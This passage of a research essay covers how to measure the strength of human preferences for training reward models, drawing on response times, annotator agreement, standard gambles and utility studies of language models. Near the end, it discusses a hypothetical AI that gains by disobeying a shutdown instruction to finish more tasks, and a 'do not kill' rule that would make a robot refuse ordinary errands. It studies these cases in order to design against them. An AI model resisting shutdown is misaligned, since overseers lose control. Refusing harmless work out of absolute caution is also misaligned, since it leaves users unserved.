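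For language, Kaufmann and colleagues used human data from MultiPref, which has four judgments of each pair, the time each annotator spent, and labels of "slight" or "clear" preference. They trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and compared different signals for ranking the comparisons:

| Signal | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random ranking | 47.7% |
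| Response time | 47.2% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Agreement | 55.6% |

Human response times were no better than random numbers, and using them made the reward model worse. One likely reason is that MultiPref's times include time spent filling in extra ratings and writing justifications. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement between annotators. Grouping comparisons by length as well as by annotator weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05. A simpler task might produce more useful times, but this experiment doesn't support using the times developers already have.

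Agreement improved the results by 3 points, but the agreement score also includes how strong each preference was. A clear preference counts as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, votes on opposite sides cancel, and the total is divided by four. Four slight preferences for the same answer therefore score 0.5, as do three clear preferences against one clear preference. Some of the improvement may come from the strength labels, although these helped little on their own.

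The comparison also gives ResponseRank information from four annotators and Bradley-Terry a label from only one. But giving Bradley-Terry the agreement scores as target probabilities improved it by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. So ranking by agreement seems to work better than treating agreement as a probability.

None of this shows that the distances improved, because nobody knows the true utilities of the answers in MultiPref, and RewardBench 2 mostly measures order. Annotator agreement did help on the part of the benchmark with several correct answers, which is encouraging because performance there partly depends on how the scores are spaced.

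### Fast, unanimous and unimportant

Larger differences also speed up choices when people have no stake in the answer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 1967 experiment by Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer in which people picked the larger of two numbers faster when the numbers were further apart. Their speed reflected how easily they could tell the numbers apart rather than how much they cared about the answer.

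An annotator can take just seconds to reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, while noticing that a recommended dose is dangerous may require careful reading or looking something up. If we treated faster choices as stronger preferences, we would rank the spelling mistake as the more important flaw.

People may also be more careful when they think a choice matters. Suppose the utility difference is 1 for a spelling question and 2 for a medical one, but the annotator sets the barrier at 1 for spelling and 3 for medicine. The average decision time is 0.76 for spelling and 1.5 for medicine, so the choice with the larger utility difference is slower. Grouping by annotator doesn't help, because the same person sets different barriers for the two questions. With many judgments of each pair, we could work out both the barrier and the utility difference from the choice rate and the average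 time, but one judgment is not enough.

Another problem is that response times include the time people spend taking in the options. Researchers often subtract a fixed amount for this, which is reasonable for pictures of snacks, but Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks the amount may depend on the text. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that response times also reflect people's strategies, how fast they move, and how complex or similar the options are.

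Annotator agreement has a more basic limitation than response times because it contains no information beyond the votes. It is a choice rate, the share of annotators who choose an answer. Collecting it for each pair gives better estimates than a single vote, but like a reward gap, it may show only that a difference is easy to see.

### Do the signals predict choices under risk?

There is good evidence that response times contain information about how people gamble. Konovalov and Krajbich had 61 people choose between a sure amount of money and an even chance of a gain or a loss, and everyone got the same first question. Response times to a single question could rank people by loss aversion, and the ranking matched one based on all their choices to a statistically significant degree. People in another group were slowest when they valued the two options about equally, and when they saw the same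 question again, they were more likely to reverse a slow choice than a fast one.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested whether response times help predict lottery choices that they had left out of the analysis. They used the method for symmetric noise, which infers a preference between two lotteries from how often and how quickly a person chose each over a third. It correctly predicted 76% of these choices in one dataset and 72% in another. Standard methods, which assume a particular shape for the utility function and the noise, predicted at most 60% and 59%.

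This is a large improvement, but only in ordering the lotteries. The method doesn't estimate a utility function, so it doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are in value. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added the assumption needed to predict how often people would choose each lottery, its advantage over standard methods disappeared.

The type of gamble can also affect speed. *Preference reversals* (2016) studied cases in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on the other. These choices were slower than the rest, as we would expect if people were nearly indifferent between the two lotteries. But among the remaining choices, people took longer when they picked a lottery with a small chance of a large prize.

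In all these experiments, people were choosing between gambles, so their response times reflected their attitude to risk as well as how much they valued the prizes. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers isn't taking a gamble. Even if the annotator's response times measured felt value perfectly, a cautious person's risk utility could differ from that value. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test either signal on gambles. Researchers could time people as they choose between guaranteed outcomes, or measure how much they agree, and check whether the distances inferred between those outcomes predict which gambles between them people accept.

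## Would asking about gambles settle the matter?

A system that acts under risk needs data on which gambles people would accept, and the most direct way to get it is to offer people gambles. Developers could do this for chatbot answers by adapting the standard gamble from health economics.

### A standard gamble for answers

Suppose an annotator has ranked three answers to a prompt. We then ask the annotator to choose between sending a user the middle answer for certain and taking a gamble that sends the best answer with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The answer has to go to someone else, because an annotator who has read all three already has the best one. If we set the utility of the worst answer at 0 and the best at 1, the middle answer's utility is the p at which the annotator has no preference between the two options.

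We can find this value by halving the range with each question. If the middle answer is worth 0.80 to the annotator, the choices are:

| Chance of the best answer | Annotator's choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Middle answer | 0.50 to 1 |
| 75% | Middle answer | 0.75 to 1 |
| 87.5% | Gamble | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 81.25% | Gamble | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 78.125% | Middle answer | 0.78125 to 0.8125 |

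Five questions narrow the utility to a range 1/32 wide, or about 0.03. A mistake on the first question would ruin the result, since every later question would fall in the wrong half. But people are most likely to make mistakes when the options are nearly equal, and those mistakes do little harm. If the annotator wrongly chose the middle answer on the fourth question, the final range would be 0.81 to 0.84.

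Asking about gambles would take a moderate amount of extra time. If reading an answer takes 30 seconds, an ordinary comparison takes about a minute. Each step in Janssen and colleagues' time trade-off interviews took roughly ten seconds. At that pace, reading three answers, ranking them and considering five gambles would take about two and a half minutes.

However, gambles between answers to the same prompt don't show how much one prompt matters compared with another. Ana and Ben disagree about whether the medical or the spelling prompt is more important, but they would make the same choices in all such gambles. To tell them apart, we need gambles that involve both prompts. Suppose a system gives bad answers to both, and we can either correct the spelling answer for certain or correct the medical answer with probability p. If Ana is indifferent when p is 1%, the medical correction is worth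 100 times as much to her as the spelling correction. Ben would choose the spelling correction even if the medical one were certain.

Halving the range works badly for ratios this large. After five questions, we would know only that Ana's p is below about 3%, so the medical correction could be worth 32 times as much as the spelling one or 32,000 times as much. Lowering the chance tenfold each time until her choice changes would work better, but then she has to judge very small probabilities.

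### Learning from decisions people already make

People also take risks in ordinary life, and we can learn from those decisions without inventing gambles. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses inverse decision theory. This method uses yes-or-no decisions that someone made without knowing all the facts to infer how bad they consider two kinds of mistake.

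Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can treat someone who isn't having one or fail to treat someone who is. Each mistake has a cost compared with the correct decision, and only the ratio of these costs affects what the doctor should do. We can therefore set the cost of unnecessary treatment at c and the cost of a missed heart attack at 1 − c. If q is the probability of a heart attack given the test results, treating has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, and not treating has an expected cost of q × (1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

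q ≥ c

If a doctor treats patients whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least 10%, c is 0.1, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Each decision is in effect a choice between gambles, and the doctor is indifferent at the 10% threshold.

If every patient either certainly is or certainly isn't having a heart attack, all sensible doctors make the same decisions, whatever their threshold c. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can reliably estimate c in that case, however many decisions it learns from. Developers face the same problem when they compare only answers whose consequences are certain.

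When there is uncertainty, the number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is at most

log(2/δ) / (d × ε)

Here d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If all probabilities of a heart attack are equally common, d is 1, and matching the precision of the five questions above with 95% confidence takes about 236 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 2,400. Five well-chosen questions are much more efficient, but observed decisions have real consequences and require no extra work from the doctor. Laidlaw and Russell also proved that no method can beat this bound by more than a constant factor.

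The doctor doesn't have to be perfectly rational. If we know that a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, we can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements, find the threshold on that scale, and use the same bound. If we don't know which information the doctor ignores, we may have to work that out too. We can do so under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions we need to observe can grow with 1/ε², so halving the error ε may take four times as many. But if we know only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal overall, even unlimited data may not determine c.

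This approach could help put different prompts on one scale. Suppose a user can spend five minutes checking an answer, and checking always catches errors. If the user checks medical answers whenever the chance of an error is above 2%, a medical error is as bad as losing 5 / 0.02 = 250 minutes. If the same user checks recipes only when the chance is above 50%, an error in a recipe is as bad as losing 10 minutes. A developer could estimate how bad each error is from the user's behaviour, without asking the user directly.

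But we would also need to know what the user thought the chance of an error was. Laidlaw and Russell assume that we can calculate the probabilities and that people maximize expected utility, and they leave other theories of choice to future work. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for losses, people treat a 10% chance as 17% and a 90% chance as about 77%. In Laidlaw and Russell's doctor example, a threshold of 10% would then mean that the doctor considers a missed heart attack about 4.6 times as bad as unnecessary treatment, rather than nine times.

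Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used a similar approach to study language models instead of people. They gave four models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient had a condition. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated the costs of false alarms, missed diagnoses and deferrals that best explained the decisions, and compared them with the costs the models reported when asked. The table shows how often each set of costs predicted the model's actual decision:

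| Model | Reported costs | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because Yamin and colleagues appear to have fitted them to the same decisions they were predicting. Some models also deferred almost every time, which made their decisions easy to predict. Still, the reported costs did badly enough to cast doubt on asking language models to describe their own priorities.

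The last column also shows a problem with using gambles to measure preferences. Adding a model's own probability estimate to the prompt gave it no new evidence, but it made the model defer less and substantially changed the inferred costs. If people react the same way, a question that states the odds may measure different preferences from the ones they act on when the odds aren't stated.

### Do utilities from sure choices predict gambles?

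We wouldn't need to ask about gambles if utilities estimated from ordinary comparisons already predicted which gambles people accept. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering*, but for language models' own choices rather than people's.

They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. Each model judged each selected pair 20 times, ten in each order. The researchers then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has an average utility and its own amount of noise. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of the choices in pairs left out of the fitting.

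The researchers also included lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for ordinary outcomes, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. If the two match, the scale estimated from choices between certain outcomes also works for risky ones. Davidson and Marschak proposed a similar check for people in 1958.

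The error was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between error and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues found the same trend for lotteries with unstated odds, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.68 in an earlier version of *Utility Engineering*. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances.

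A strong correlation doesn't show whether the errors are small enough. They ranged from roughly 0.3 to 1.0 on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3, so the lowest were around 5% of the whole scale. But some agreement is automatic, because any sensible chooser values a lottery somewhere between its best and worst prizes. If the prizes have utilities of 0 and 1, the utility of an even gamble can't be more than 0.5 from their average. A more convincing test would check whether the fitted scale predicts gambles better than other scales that put the outcomes in the same order.

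Large quantities would make such a test more demanding. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fits a model's utilities for different amounts of the same good. On a logarithmic scale, an even gamble between saving 10 lives and saving 1,000 is worth as much as saving 100 for certain. A chooser who cares about the expected number of lives would value the gamble the same as saving 505 for certain. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found this second pattern with money. When the small model Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it nearly always chose the option with the higher average payout. The two results don't contradict each other, because they involve different models and different goods. But they show how a scale could fit choices between certain outcomes very well and still wrongly predict choices between gambles.

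Some models have no risk utility to find. Tak and colleagues found that models that didn't reason before answering often violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither expected utility nor prospect theory describes how Gemma-2-9B chooses between gambles with three outcomes.

The choice rates may also partly reflect habits unrelated to value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that some models choose between nearly identical options by their position. If a model always picks the first of two similar outcomes, and each order is shown ten times, it will choose each outcome exactly 50% of the time, whether the real difference is tiny or moderate.

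Even a coherent scale may not influence what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94% of held-out choices. They gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged best. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one in only 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were told to try hard, their work beat work from the same prompt without that instruction in 76.8% of comparisons. This experiment didn't involve gambles, but it is a reason not to assume that a scale from one kind of question applies to other behaviour.

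There is some encouraging evidence from health, where a model of people's rankings predicted average standard gamble values reasonably well. Scores from comparisons of chatbot answers may not predict gamble values as well, because answers vary in many more ways than the health states in a questionnaire.

### How the answers could mislead

Annotators would probably bring the biases found in health interviews, such as loss aversion, to gambles about chatbot answers.

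Probability weighting is most serious for rare but terrible outcomes, where developers most need gambles. Suppose someone considers a certain spelling mistake exactly as bad as a 0.1% chance of recommending a dangerous dose. Taken at face value, this makes the dangerous dose 1,000 times as bad. But if we extend Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, people treat a 0.1% chance as about 0.8%, which makes the dose only about 120 times as bad. This figure is rough because the curve comes from much larger probabilities, but the ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of eight.

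We can avoid tiny probabilities by using outcomes of intermediate importance. If a spelling mistake is as bad as a 10% chance of a wrong date, a wrong date is as bad as a 10% chance of a broken program, and a broken program is as bad as a 10% chance of a dangerous dose, then the dose is again 1,000 times as bad as the spelling mistake. But errors multiply along the chain. If each step overstates the ratio by 20%, the final ratio is 73% too high.

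Another option is to keep the probability at 1/3, which people weigh about correctly on average, and vary the outcomes. Abdellaoui and colleagues did this with money. Developers can't gradually improve an answer the way they can increase a sum of money, but they could vary how many minutes the user would lose to an error.

Better software for choosing the questions would not remove these biases. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes an efficient way to choose pairs of lotteries that narrow down a person's utility function, but the method assumes the person answers without error.

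### When people refuse to gamble

Some annotators may refuse any gamble in which a user could die. Suppose someone prefers the best of three answers to the middle one, but would choose the middle answer for certain over any gamble between the best answer and a deadly one, even with a 99.9999% chance of the best. If the best answer has a utility of 1 and the deadly one 0, no number can represent the middle answer's utility, because it would have to be less than 1 but greater than every probability below 1.

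This person violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because no gamble is exactly as good as the middle answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss how to represent such preferences. Ordinary numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning enough copies of any positive amount add up to more than any larger amount. A non-Archimedean utility lets one consideration outweigh any amount of another.

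Their main example is an AI system that should obey an instruction to shut down. Suppose obeying is worth 10 and each completed task is worth 3. The system does better by disobeying if this lets it complete four more tasks. Making obedience worth more only increases the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. Making it infinitely valuable doesn't work, because every plan that involves obeying would then have infinite value, and the system couldn't choose between them.

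Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. The system first compares how well two plans follow the shutdown instruction, and considers the tasks only if the plans tie. Mazeika and colleagues similarly say that ordinary utilities can represent strict moral rules only by using infinite values.

Giving absolute priority to avoiding deaths is hard in practice because almost everything carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with "do not kill" at the top of its list might refuse to drive to fetch coffee, because driving could kill someone. A chatbot with the same priority would prefer a useless answer to a medical question over an excellent one if the useless answer were even slightly less likely to contribute to a death. Benavoli and colleagues consider the shutdown rule easier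 to apply because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences.

Most people who refuse to gamble with lives in an interview presumably still drive, which also risks lives. Their refusal may mean that they consider a death extremely but not infinitely bad, or that they object to the question. We could test this by lowering the risk. Someone who refuses a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death but accepts a one-in-a-billion chance has a finite trade-off, which an ordinary scale can represent. For someone who refuses at any risk, we need two scales, one for deaths and one for everything else. Gambles that carry no risk of death can still measure the second scale.

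Other people may be unable to compare the options at all. Benavoli and colleagues model someone who judges answers by two standards and, when forced to choose, gives them slightly different weights each time. If the weights average one half, the chance of choosing A over B is

Φ( (d₁ + d₂) / (2 × τ × |d₁ − d₂|) )

where d₁ and d₂ are A's advantages by each standard, τ measures how much the weights vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Suppose τ is 0.1. If A is kinder by 3 but less honest by 2, its average advantage is 0.5 and people choose it 84% of the time. If A is better by 0.5 on both standards, its average advantage is the same, but they choose it every time. A Bradley-Terry model would treat the second difference as much larger.

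Gambles don't solve this problem if we force people to answer. Suppose the middle answer is worth 0.9 by one standard and 0.6 by the other. The annotator may have no settled preference between that answer and a gamble with a 60% to 90% chance of the best answer. Repeatedly halving the range would still produce a precise-looking utility such as 0.73, but the same procedure might produce 0.85 the next day. Letting annotators say they can't decide would instead give a range from 0.6 to 0.9, which is less convenient but more accurate.

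### A few gambles as anchors

Developers could still train a reward model on ordinary comparisons, then use a small number of gambles to check and correct its scale, much as health economists use a few time trade-offs to anchor values estimated from choices. Zhao and colleagues' work also suggests that a modest number of cardinal questions can prevent most of the worst-case loss from rankings.

Even one gamble can rule out a scale. In the earlier example with two link functions, both scales fitted the same choice rates but predicted different choices between the middle outcome and a 20% chance of the best one. We can offer someone that choice and reject whichever scale mispredicts what they choose.

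With more gambles, developers could fit a curve that converts reward gaps into utilities. Suppose they have 100,000 comparisons that took a minute each, and they add standard gambles for 300 sets of three answers, at two and a half minutes per set. The gambles would take about 12 hours, compared with almost 1,700 for the comparisons, so labeling time isn't the main obstacle.

The harder problem is that the same reward gap can reflect different strengths of preference. If a spelling mistake and a dangerous dose produce equal gaps, any curve that depends only on the gap must convert them to the same utility. The conversion would also have to depend on what the answers are about. The 300 sets would therefore need to cover many kinds of prompt and include gambles between prompts. Developers would then have to test whether the conversion works for topics that none of the gambles covered.

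To justify the extra work, the corrected scores would have to predict new gambles better than the original scores do, on prompts and annotators left out of the fitting. They should also outperform scores corrected with strength labels or stated payments that took as long to collect. Developers could estimate the scale from gambles with varying probabilities and test it on gambles with a fixed probability and varying outcomes, because a consistent bias would improve predictions for gambles of the same type. They could also repeat Whitfill and Slocum's experiment and check whether the corrected scores predict which of two whole models people prefer, since that choice involves no probabilities. They should report how many annotators refused to gamble or couldn't decide, because dropping those people would make the scale look more reliable than it is.
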